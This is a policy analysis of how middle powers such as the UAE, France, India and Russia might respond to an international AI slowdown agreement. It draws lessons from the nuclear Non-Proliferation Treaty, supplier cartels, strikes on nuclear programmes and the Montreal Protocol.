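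Money is another motive. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that a single country that rejects a pause would become the leading candidate for a "compute haven", attracting the investment that others had turned away. Its leaders would also gain support at home by defying America, which has become unpopular with many electorates. But Leicht was mainly criticising a proposed American ban on new data centres, which would leave China free to sell chips. If America and China both enforced a chip embargo, a haven could attract plenty of money but buy few chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes that members of an agreement ban imports of AI services from non-members, so the haven would lose many of its customers.

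Military fears are harder to address. The great powers would keep the strong models they already have, so a government that worries about American or Chinese cyberattacks might see catching up as self-defence. Prestige is a weaker motive for breaking the slowdown, since a government can show off a respectable national model without trying to pass the frontier.

Each of these motives is stronger when a government doesn't believe in the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away, or easy to control, sees only drawbacks in membership.

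### What holds them back

Trying to break a slowdown would put a mid-sized state in conflict with both the United States and China, and most such states rely on at least one of them for trade, weapons and chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone. A successful attempt might also kill the state's own citizens. That risk should deter any government that believes in it, but other governments will ignore it.

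A slowdown would also make being behind less harmful. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. It sees the greatest danger for these countries when progress is fast and the gap is large, because Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict access. An agreement would slow the frontier, and the gap would probably shrink as followers caught up. A country could then do well by using existing models well, and *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) already considers this the race that middle powers can win.

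### Four countries

**The United Arab Emirates** has the strongest commercial motive of the four. It has spent heavily to become a place where others run their AI, and a low cap on training would reduce demand for its data centres. But it buys American arms, hosts American forces and runs its largest AI project with American companies. In May 2025 it promised Washington that it would align its security rules with America's and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. G42 had earlier removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to keep its access to American technology. This record suggests that the UAE would join after bargaining hard over the terms. Plan A might even suit the UAE, because it would let data centres keep growing in third countries.

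**France** wants independence more than superintelligence. In November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe could not subcontract its independence and called for a "European preference" in AI, according to Xinhua's *La France et les Pays-Bas organiseront une réunion sur l'indépendance européenne* (2026). Two days later he set a target of one gigawatt of European computing capacity before the end of 2028, according to Njeh's *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (2026). He put the cost at about €50 billion over five years and said the capacity would let the French developer Mistral stay in the competition or even go further. On 2 December the French presidency announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for "sovereign" AI research (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). At the same Paris summit, eight European companies joined forces to "win the AI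 race", according to Euronews' *Sommet des Tech Creators à Paris* (2026).

At the computing power per gigawatt that OpenAI had in 2025, Macron's target equals about 900,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips could reach the MIRI cap in under an hour and match Grok 4's training compute in 16 days. France would therefore have to abandon its main AI policy to join an agreement as strict as MIRI's. France also has its own nuclear weapons and depends less than most allies on American protection.

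However, France's plans rely on American chips. ASML, whose machines the coalition would need, became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025, which gives France and the Netherlands a reason to bargain together. France would probably refuse a treaty that two other countries had written and could run without it, but might accept similar limits if it had a seat on the council. Its position could also change after it elects a new president in 2027.

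**India** has told its officials to favour building AI. The AI governance guidelines that its technology ministry published in November 2025 include "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles. Prime Minister Narendra Modi has called for global rules on AI, but stresses that poorer countries must have access to the technology. India has also long objected to treaties that allow some states a technology and deny it to others, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it refused to join.

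In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) counts India, South Korea and Singapore among the "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and ties to both great powers. They gain influence by delaying commitments, siding with each power only on selected issues and mediating between rival sets of rules. An India that followed this pattern would delay signing, keep its subsidised computing programme going and ask for a lot in return for its signature, rather than race. Its 38,000 government-backed chips serve many small developers, so India would have to change its policy sharply to attempt breakout.

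**Russia** is a great military power with an AI industry well behind those of the United States and China. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin told a Moscow conference that Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign AI models, and called for a national task force on generative AI. Western sanctions since 2022 have cut off most of Russia's legal access to advanced chips, so the United States has little left to withhold. China has much more influence, because much of Russia's imported electronics comes from or through China.

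Russia could still benefit from a slowdown that limited American military AI, which it can't match. It might also join to get sanctions relief and then resist inspections. With so few chips, it seems unlikely to build superintelligence from scratch. It is more likely to steal model weights or host researchers banned from working in other countries.

None of the four has announced a plan to overtake the great powers during a pause, but this is weak evidence of their intentions because no pause exists yet. All four have reasons to bargain or delay. The UAE, France and India are more likely to weaken a slowdown gradually through their existing programmes than to try to overtake the great powers, unless the terms of membership leave room for those programmes.

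### Could mid-sized states lead the restraint?

Mid-sized states might instead demand a slowdown from the great powers, because they have little chance of winning the race and would be harmed by any disasters it caused. Under a 2025 proposal, they would form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's AI research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim the right of self-defence.

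The treaty would define each red line and its penalty in advance, and all members would act together so that no single country faced all the retaliation. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Each new member would then add to the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually one great power might join, which would put heavy pressure on the other.

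The European Union and India together would just meet both conditions. Even combined, the EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Mexico have only about 13 percent of the world's population, so the plan might depend on India, whose official guidelines favour innovation over restraint.

A critic objected that the United States could press the coalition's members one at a time, rather than confront them as a whole, and make early defection attractive to each. Those who proposed the coalition conceded that their first version did not deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. They replied that members would ultimately need to be deeply convinced that superintelligence threatens their existence, either through extinction or through permanent rule by one or two great powers. They think a government would be difficult to tempt if it expected an American superintelligence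 to dismantle its state even in the best case.

That answer is sound for governments that already hold this conviction, but few seem to. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) describes a "Middle Power Charter" that Canadian experts have urged on Canada and the EU, and says the charter should centre on technological sovereignty. Work on how these countries could protect AI safety is at an early stage. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million, in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for research on their role, including as neutral parties who could verify an agreement.

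The same fears can also lead to calls for more AI. In an interview introduced by Reed, Leicht argues that countries without frontier models will bear the risks and miss most of the benefits, and that allied democracies should build their own for about $500 billion over four years. Macron's €50 billion over five years is roughly a tenth as much per year. A government persuaded by this argument would want to race to build frontier models just when the proposed coalition needed it to hold back.

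Forethought advises mid-sized democracies against racing. It thinks they should make themselves too useful for the United States to abandon. They could host secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models, buy large stakes in AI companies, and support American foreign policy. Forethought also thinks they should build a relationship with China, so that they could credibly threaten to redirect chips and chipmaking machines there if Washington cut them off. If one power still seemed about to dominate, Forethought would have them demand a pause and insist that any superintelligence refuse to help its owner crush other countries.

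This strategy uses the rivalry between the United States and China, which a slowdown agreement would weaken. If both powers enforced the same embargo, other states could not bargain with one by threatening to turn to the other. The Netherlands and South Korea would keep some leverage as suppliers, but France, India and the UAE would lose more of theirs. Those three would do best to bargain while the two powers were still negotiating, and they might oppose a deal that left them out even if they wanted AI to slow down.

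### Would researchers and money move abroad?

An unwilling or indifferent government could still end up with a dangerous programme if banned researchers and their investors moved to its country. During the American government's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, some Europeans hoped to attract the whole company. Leicht explained in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that Anthropic could not simply leave, because it needed American computing power and capital markets. It was getting about a million Amazon chips at one American project, while all of Europe's public AI supercomputers had roughly 57,000.

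A slowdown would weaken both ties. Researchers would lose little by leaving a million chips they could no longer use for their work, and investors might prefer a small project abroad to a banned one at home. The embargo would still limit what the project abroad could do.

Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprints questions from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, about how a deal between only the United States and China would prevent this. He asks whether Washington would need capital controls to stop Americans from funding chip factories, data centres and laboratories in other countries, and whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers. Ball notes that both measures are common in autocracies, and asks whether the agreement would therefore have to include every country able to host large data centres.

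Instead of closing the border, the MIRI team proposes measures that each restrict liberty in a different way. Member states would ban their citizens and companies from assisting forbidden research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to do such work would risk arrest. Governments would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states, and would pay former AI developers to do safer research.

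| Measure | What it would hinder | Cost to liberty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital controls | Investment in forbidden projects abroad | Governments inspect private investments and block some lawful ones |
| Revoking passports | Emigration of experts | People lose the right to leave without having done anything wrong |
| "Do not assist" rules | Help for forbidden research anywhere | Teaching and publishing can become crimes, and vague limits may frighten people away from legal work |
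| Paid alternative work | Recruitment by holdouts | Little direct cost, but the state gains influence over careers |

Democracies already use narrow versions of the first and third measures. Since 2022, American rules have restricted how US citizens can help China make advanced chips, and since January 2025 the Treasury has limited American investment in Chinese AI. A slowdown would extend such rules to friendly countries and to ordinary academic activity, a much larger intrusion. If more states joined the agreement, there would be fewer places to do forbidden work and so less need to extend the rules this far.

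Paid work is the least coercive measure and looks affordable. If the top companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, paying each $1 million would cost $5 billion a year. But a rich holdout could offer 300 of the most valuable people $10 million each for $3 billion. Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million in 2025, so the coalition could not count on outbidding everyone. It would have to rely partly on researchers who agreed with the slowdown or did not want to live abroad under threat of arrest.

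### What could membership offer?

The main incentive the MIRI team proposes is access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses, such as medical research. Richer members would also share the costs of monitoring and give poorer members technical help. The founders would set up the inspection system before most small countries joined, so latecomers would avoid the most expensive years.

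These offers would appeal to different governments. India could benefit from cheap computing and help with inspections. The UAE doesn't need financial help, but would value replacement chips and the right to host supervised clusters. France might care more about a vote on the council and Mistral's freedom to work below the limits. Russia would probably want sanctions relief or military concessions, which an AI agreement could provide only as part of a larger settlement.

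An inducement also has to be believable. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, less than two weeks after the company announced that it would extend its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff, and the company shut the models down for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to DW, but other governments had seen that access could disappear suddenly. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters that Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies on single dominant suppliers", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

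Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects access to become scarcer because of security worries, a shortage of computing power, and Washington's habit of using whatever it controls as leverage. A slowdown could ease the shortage, because companies could serve customers with chips they now use for training, but it would not remove the other two causes. In the earlier numerical example, a government stayed out when membership was worth 5 and joined when it was worth 6. If it thought it had only a 90 percent chance of getting what the coalition promised, an offer of 6 would be worth 5.4 and the government would stay out.

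Leicht proposes that allies host American data centres on favourable terms in return for contracts that guarantee access. If an American company broke its contract, the host could turn off the electricity. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that such deals would bind Europe even more tightly to American companies. Under a slowdown agreement, China could offer each member a separate supply of computing, so that neither China nor the United States could cut off a member's access on its own.

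Putting supervised clusters on members' own territory would be the most convincing guarantee, because Washington and Beijing could not easily take the chips back. That would also make it the most dangerous, since a member that expelled the inspectors would still have the hardware for a breakout. A government that intended to race would have no reason to help disable its own clusters, so the notice period in the MIRI draft would provide little protection.

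## How did the nuclear powers deal with holdouts?

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states that give up nuclear weapons get help with nuclear energy in return, although some of that help can bring them closer to a bomb. The treaty is the nearest precedent for a slowdown agreement because two rival superpowers negotiated most of it and then worked together to keep nuclear weapons from weaker states.

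The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get the bomb, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.

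According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), 57 states had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty by the end of 1970, and it now has 191 members. Gibbons (2021), in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, counts five states outside it. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the United Nations does not accept that withdrawal as legitimate.

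### Why did the superpowers cooperate?

Scholars used to explain the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which most states willingly gave up weapons because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced everyone else to stay unarmed. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the treaty depended on both consent and coercion. A few states wanted the bomb whatever others did, so the superpowers had to coerce them. This was practical only because most states complied voluntarily.

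The United States and the Soviet Union also had to work together, so that they could share the burden and neither could exploit the other's restraint. Coe and Vaynman trace their willingness to cooperate to earlier experience with allies that had acquired nuclear weapons, since France became harder for Washington to manage and China harder for Moscow. They support the theory with records of the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules.

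The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this account of the motive. In a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), he argues that the Soviet Union cared more about West Germany than about China, and that the superpowers turned to cooperation once each could destroy the other. On this view, they restrained their allies as part of a wider effort to avoid nuclear war. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Washington and Beijing could work together against AI holdouts while competing over most other things. Nuti's account implies that they would first have to be seriously afraid of where their own rivalry was heading.

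### How many states got the bomb?

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017), the standard count, lists 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched a programme and ten acquired deliverable weapons. So about a third of the countries that explored a programme got the bomb, as did more than half of those that launched one.

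Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, six had them before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. These were the five recognised powers and Israel. India followed in 1974, South Africa around 1979, Pakistan in the 1980s and North Korea by 2006. A new nuclear state appeared about every four years before the treaty and about every 14 years after it. India, South Africa and Pakistan were all outside the treaty when they built their weapons, and North Korea had announced its withdrawal three years before its first test.

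The slowdown in nuclear proliferation doesn't prove that the treaty worked, since the states that most wanted weapons may have got them first. The individual cases show more about which kinds of pressure made a difference.

### Allies that gave way

South Korea began looking for a way to build nuclear weapons in 1969, after President Nixon said that America's allies should do more to defend themselves. By the mid-1970s it was negotiating to buy heavy-water reactors from Canada and a French reprocessing plant, which would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American analysts thought it could have a weapon within ten years.

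*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how Washington stopped the purchase. The Ford administration first offered South Korea a share in a multinational reprocessing centre, and Seoul hoped to play this offer off against the French one. Washington then put pressure on the sellers. France agreed to withdraw if compensated, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless Seoul cancelled the French deal. The United States also threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea and stop funding reactors it had already sold there. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. Some enrichment experiments continued, but President Chun Doo-hwan ended the effort by 1981.

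Taiwan took longer to stop. It gave up reprocessing under American pressure in the 1970s but later resumed secret work. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan close its main research reactor.

Both governments relied on America for their defence. In a 2015 study of West Germany, the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy calls the use of such dependence "alliance coercion". The protector threatens to abandon an ally that seeks the bomb and promises to defend one that does not. Gerzhoy argues that the promise alone is not enough, because an ally that doubts it has a reason to want its own weapons.

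Economic dependence worked in a similar way. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) compares countries from 1950 to 2000. It finds that after Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, sanctions deterred states that depended on the United States from starting nuclear programmes, but did not stop programmes already under way. Only isolated governments with little to lose went ahead and were punished, so the sanctions that Washington imposed usually failed. Judging sanctions by those cases alone would wrongly suggest that they were useless.

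Coe criticises Miller's later book for neglecting the Soviet Union's part in this, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book. In *The End of Inhibition?* (2023), Anderson, Bell and Tretter likewise stress that American pressure is much weaker against a state with another powerful patron. They borrow the term "sheltered pursuit" for a weapons programme under such protection.

Miller's finding is only partly encouraging for a slowdown agreement. South Korea and the UAE depend heavily on the United States, so the threat of sanctions should deter them from starting a forbidden project. But many mid-sized states will already have national AI programmes when an agreement begins, and sanctions have a poor record against existing programmes. The coalition would have a better chance if it asked those states to keep their programmes below a limit rather than close them.

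### States that never joined

Israel built its bomb with a French reactor at Dimona and had a weapon by about 1967. The United States sent inspectors in the 1960s, but Israel controlled what they saw. Washington's most obvious leverage was to refuse to sell Israel F-4 fighter jets unless it signed the NPT, but Washington valued Israel too much to do that. In 1969 Nixon in effect accepted an Israeli arsenal as long as Israel neither tested nor announced it.

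India succeeded because its suppliers were competing. Homi Bhabha, who led its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the United States was arranging a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then made sure the Americans knew what the Soviet Union could offer. India also played Britain off against France and got a better reactor design on better terms. Canada sold it a heavy-water reactor, the United States supplied the heavy water, and an American company helped design India's reprocessing plant. India refused international inspection of its imported facilities and used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

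Gheorghe argues that the superpowers could not agree to withhold anything from India because each feared losing the Indian market to the other. India also faced only temporary consequences for staying outside the NPT. It was sanctioned after further nuclear tests in 1998, but ten years later the supplier countries exempted it from their rules and allowed it to import civilian nuclear technology. A government deciding whether to join an AI agreement could conclude that a sufficiently important holdout will eventually get a deal.

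Pakistan started its weapons programme after losing a war to India in 1971 and sped it up after India's nuclear test. The United States cut off aid in 1979, but needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan that December. According to Hal Brands, in the review forum that Maddux edited, the American defence secretary Harold Brown said the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being". Washington resumed aid, and by the time it cut it again in 1990, Pakistan, with help from China, could build a bomb.

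The United States still tried to limit the damage by pressing Israel, Pakistan and South Africa to keep their weapons hidden and untested, according to research by Or Rabinowitz and Miller discussed in the same forum. That made sense for nuclear weapons, because an open test might have pushed neighbours to build their own. The same approach would help much less with superintelligence, because a system that its makers cannot control is just as dangerous if it is kept secret.

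### One state that left and one that disarmed

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure. In the early 1990s inspectors found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

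Sanctions could do little to North Korea because it already traded so little with America. China supported some sanctions but would not risk the collapse of the North Korean government, which might have sent refugees across its border, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. Military force was also unattractive because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. North Korea thus had a protector, little trade to lose and a major city within range of its artillery. No mid-sized state in the previous section has all three, although Russia's nuclear arsenal gives it a stronger deterrent than artillery.

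South Africa built six nuclear weapons and is the only country to have given up an arsenal it made itself. President F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white minority government was preparing to negotiate away its power. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, which outside pressure had helped cause, but the government gave up the weapons only when it no longer saw a use for them.

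IAEA inspectors could check South Africa's account because enriched uranium is a physical substance. They compared the remaining stock with years of production records. A government that deleted a dangerous AI model could not offer similar proof.

### Controlling the suppliers

India's test persuaded the superpowers that the NPT was not enough. By the mid-1970s France hoped to sell reprocessing or enrichment technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea, and West Germany was helping Brazil acquire such technology. A state can use either technology to make material for a bomb. Enrichment does this by raising the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

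In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union helped create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common export rules. France and West Germany joined under pressure from both superpowers. The first guidelines, adopted in January 1976, called on members not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, but allowed them to sell power reactors subject to inspection. Decisions require unanimity, so a buyer refused by one member cannot turn to another. The two superpowers kept cooperating on these rules until the Cold War ended, despite their other conflicts.

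Gheorghe counts twelve states that between 1975 and 1980 were seeking nuclear weapons, or had or wanted the means to make them quickly. By 2014 Saudi Arabia was the only state still trying to acquire those means. No state that began trying to get the bomb in the later part of the Cold War succeeded.

The main failure came from a supplier outside the group. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took designs for centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) from the Netherlands in the 1970s. From the late 1980s, he and a network of businessmen in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a weapon design. In October 2003, American and allied agencies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television the following February. Pakistan's government blamed Khan alone, but many experts doubt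 he could have done this without official help.

Gheorghe concludes that sanctions, sabotage and threats are unlikely to stop a state while it has another source of the technology. That conclusion looks too strong given what happened with the network's own customers. Libya bought thousands of parts, never managed to build a working enrichment plant, and gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran got centrifuge designs in the late 1980s and was not known to have built a weapon almost forty years later.

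Libya got nuclear equipment from abroad but failed because it lacked engineers who could make it work. An AI holdout that obtained model weights would be in a better position, because the weights come ready to run and the holdout could ask the model how to use them.

### Bombing and sabotage

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme at that point, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was technically harder but much easier to hide. By 1991 it was close to being able to build a bomb, but the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

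Syria fits this argument less well. Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at Al Kibar in September 2007, before it had started operating. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild, and it denied that the building had been a reactor. North Korea had probably helped build it, so Syria could not easily replace it alone. Iraq, by contrast, had thousands of trained people and a decade to use them.

The denial may also have made it easier to back down. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that governments caught seeking weapons are more likely to comply if they can pretend they were never breaking the rules. Technology with both civilian and military uses makes that pretence possible, and AI chips would make it even easier. A government caught preparing an illegal training run could claim that it only wanted to build a better translation model, and the coalition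 might be wise not to challenge the claim.

In a 2010 paper, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps reported that governments were more likely to attack a state's nuclear programme, or seriously consider doing so, if they had fought that state before, if it was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests differed sharply from their own. Their 2011 paper, *Attacking the Atom*, found that some attacks had delayed the target's programme. By the criteria in the 2010 paper, the United States would be very unlikely to attack France or South Korea, even if those countries had the chips to defeat a slowdown agreement.

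Iran has faced more of these measures than any other country. It is a member of the NPT and says its programme is peaceful. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of its centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent typical of weapons.

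In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged every known Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan that Iran had only just declared, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

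By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025 or the underground enrichment plant at Isfahan. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. In the previous quarter, the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran blamed security concerns and an American offer of rewards for information about its programme. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear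 bomb while inspectors are kept out?* reports that Iran had also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 percent.

The bombing clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale. It also left outsiders knowing much less about what remained and gave Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want a deterrent. A coalition that bombed a holdout's data centre could face the same problems, and a copy of the model might also survive on a disk.

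Imperfect information also makes it hard to decide when to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches another's nuclear programme and attacks when a bomb seems imminent. Because it cannot see the programme clearly, it sometimes acts too late and sometimes starts a war by mistake. Sudden jumps in AI methods would make both errors more likely, because a project that looked years from success could finish before anyone updated that estimate.

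### Would one failure end an AI agreement?

The NPT survived four new nuclear states after 1970. North Korea can now threaten American cities, but it cannot disarm the United States, and the treaty's other members have mostly kept their promises. An AI breakout might be different. If a superintelligence killed everyone, or let its owner disable every rival, the coalition would have no chance to recover. A breakout that produced only a somewhat better model than the coalition's would be more like another small nuclear arsenal, and the agreement might survive it.

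If breakouts from an AI agreement happened at random and as often as new nuclear states have appeared since 1970, a ten-year agreement would have about a 50 percent chance of at least one. At the rate for the 35 years since 1991, when only North Korea became a nuclear state, the chance would be about 25 percent. Either figure would be a good result for nuclear diplomacy, but alarming for an AI agreement if one breakout could be fatal. These rates come from a handful of events involving a different technology, so they illustrate how high the standard of success would need to be and are not a forecast.

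The NPT also required much less of the superpowers than a slowdown agreement would. They kept their weapons and went on building more, so a new nuclear state never overtook them. Under a slowdown, the United States and China would stop at a level that a holdout could eventually pass. That risk would give them a stronger reason to enforce the rules, but also a reason to leave if enforcement seemed to be failing.

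The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement. Finke imagines a non-signatory that was far behind but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit, and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so four months' notice would let a member leave in time to stay ahead. The MIRI draft's twelve months would keep members in longer, but they might then break the agreement instead of waiting.

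A coalition of the United States and China would have a large advantage over today's nuclear powers, because holdouts could not turn to China for support. Anderson and colleagues argue that American pressure is losing its force, partly because states now have that option. In 2014, for example, Washington had to accept a non-binding promise from Vietnam not to enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell it reactors on easier terms. Iran has kept selling oil to China despite American sanctions. America's share of the world economy, adjusted for prices, fell from 20 percent in 1990 to 16 percent in 2021, but the combined share of America and China rose from about 23 to 35 percent. With China in the coalition, Russia would be the most likely protector. It has few chips to offer but could still shield a holdout diplomatically.

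### How do chips compare with fissile material?

Nuclear controls focus on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, because making it is the hardest step in building one. AI controls focus on chips for a similar reason, but chips and fissile material differ in ways that affect how easily a coalition could control them.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
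| Amount needed | About 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium, by the IAEA's planning figures | Thousands to hundreds of thousands, falling as methods improve |
| Detectability | Radiation and traces in dust, but enrichment plants can be small | No distinctive traces, but large data centres need a lot of power |
| Copying | Each kilogram has to be produced | Each chip has to be produced, but anyone can copy the resulting model |
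| Shelf life | Thousands of years or more | Probably several years |
| Commercial value | Mostly limited to nuclear energy and research | Very high in almost every industry |
| Suppliers | More than a dozen countries can enrich uranium or reprocess fuel | A few companies, with TSMC making most advanced processors |

Chip supply is the coalition's best advantage. A state can mine uranium and build centrifuges with technology from the 1970s, as Pakistan did, but no country can yet make the best AI chips alone. Chips also wear out, whereas a country can keep the plutonium for a bomb indefinitely.

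Whether uranium enrichment or AI computing is easier to hide depends on the scale. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one weapon a year can fit inside an ordinary industrial building and use less than a megawatt of power. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs more than 100 megawatts. But a group of sixteen chips looks like normal office equipment and leaves no traces in dust for inspectors to detect.

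Commercial use makes chips much harder to track. Gheorghe identified the suppliers of all 1,699 known nuclear facilities in the world, only 254 of which were enrichment or reprocessing plants. AI chips number in the millions. Restricting them also costs more, because hospitals, banks and software companies use them, while few businesses have a use for weapons-grade uranium.

Supplier states could allow nuclear energy by selling power reactors and withholding enrichment and reprocessing plants, because a reactor can't be used to make a bomb without one of those plants. AI has no comparable dividing line, because the same chips can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within a day.

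*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons, because the programmes attract monitoring and make the states more vulnerable to sanctions. Supervised clusters in the UAE or India might have a similar effect, since the host would depend on the coalition for repairs and new chips. That dependence would partly offset the risk that the host expels inspectors and keeps the hardware.

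The amount of fissile material needed for a simple bomb has changed little since 1945, because it depends mainly on physics. The compute needed for a given AI capability may fall by a factor of three or more each year. If the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, 25 kg would shrink to less than half a gram in ten years, and no inspection agency could control it.

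## What do export-control and environmental coalitions show?

Two earlier coalitions restricted products that had large commercial markets, as AI chips do and weapons-grade uranium does not. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CoCom, a group of Western governments, withheld computers and other technology from communist countries during the Cold War. Scher and colleagues discuss precedents for each article of their draft, but caution that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a plan, not that the plan will work.

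### How the Montreal Protocol reached every country

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam because they were cheap and did not burn. These gases drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The world used about a million tonnes of them in 1986. The Montreal Protocol at first required members to halve their use by the end of the 1990s, and later changes required rich countries to end it by 1996.

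The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled, had ratified it, according to *Article 16*, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. This meant that no country had to make cuts while most large users stayed out. Enough countries ratified for the protocol to start on 1 January 1989. The same rule would not suit AI, because the United States alone has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and could bring an agreement into force with ten small states and without China. An AI agreement would have to name both the United States and China as required ratifiers.

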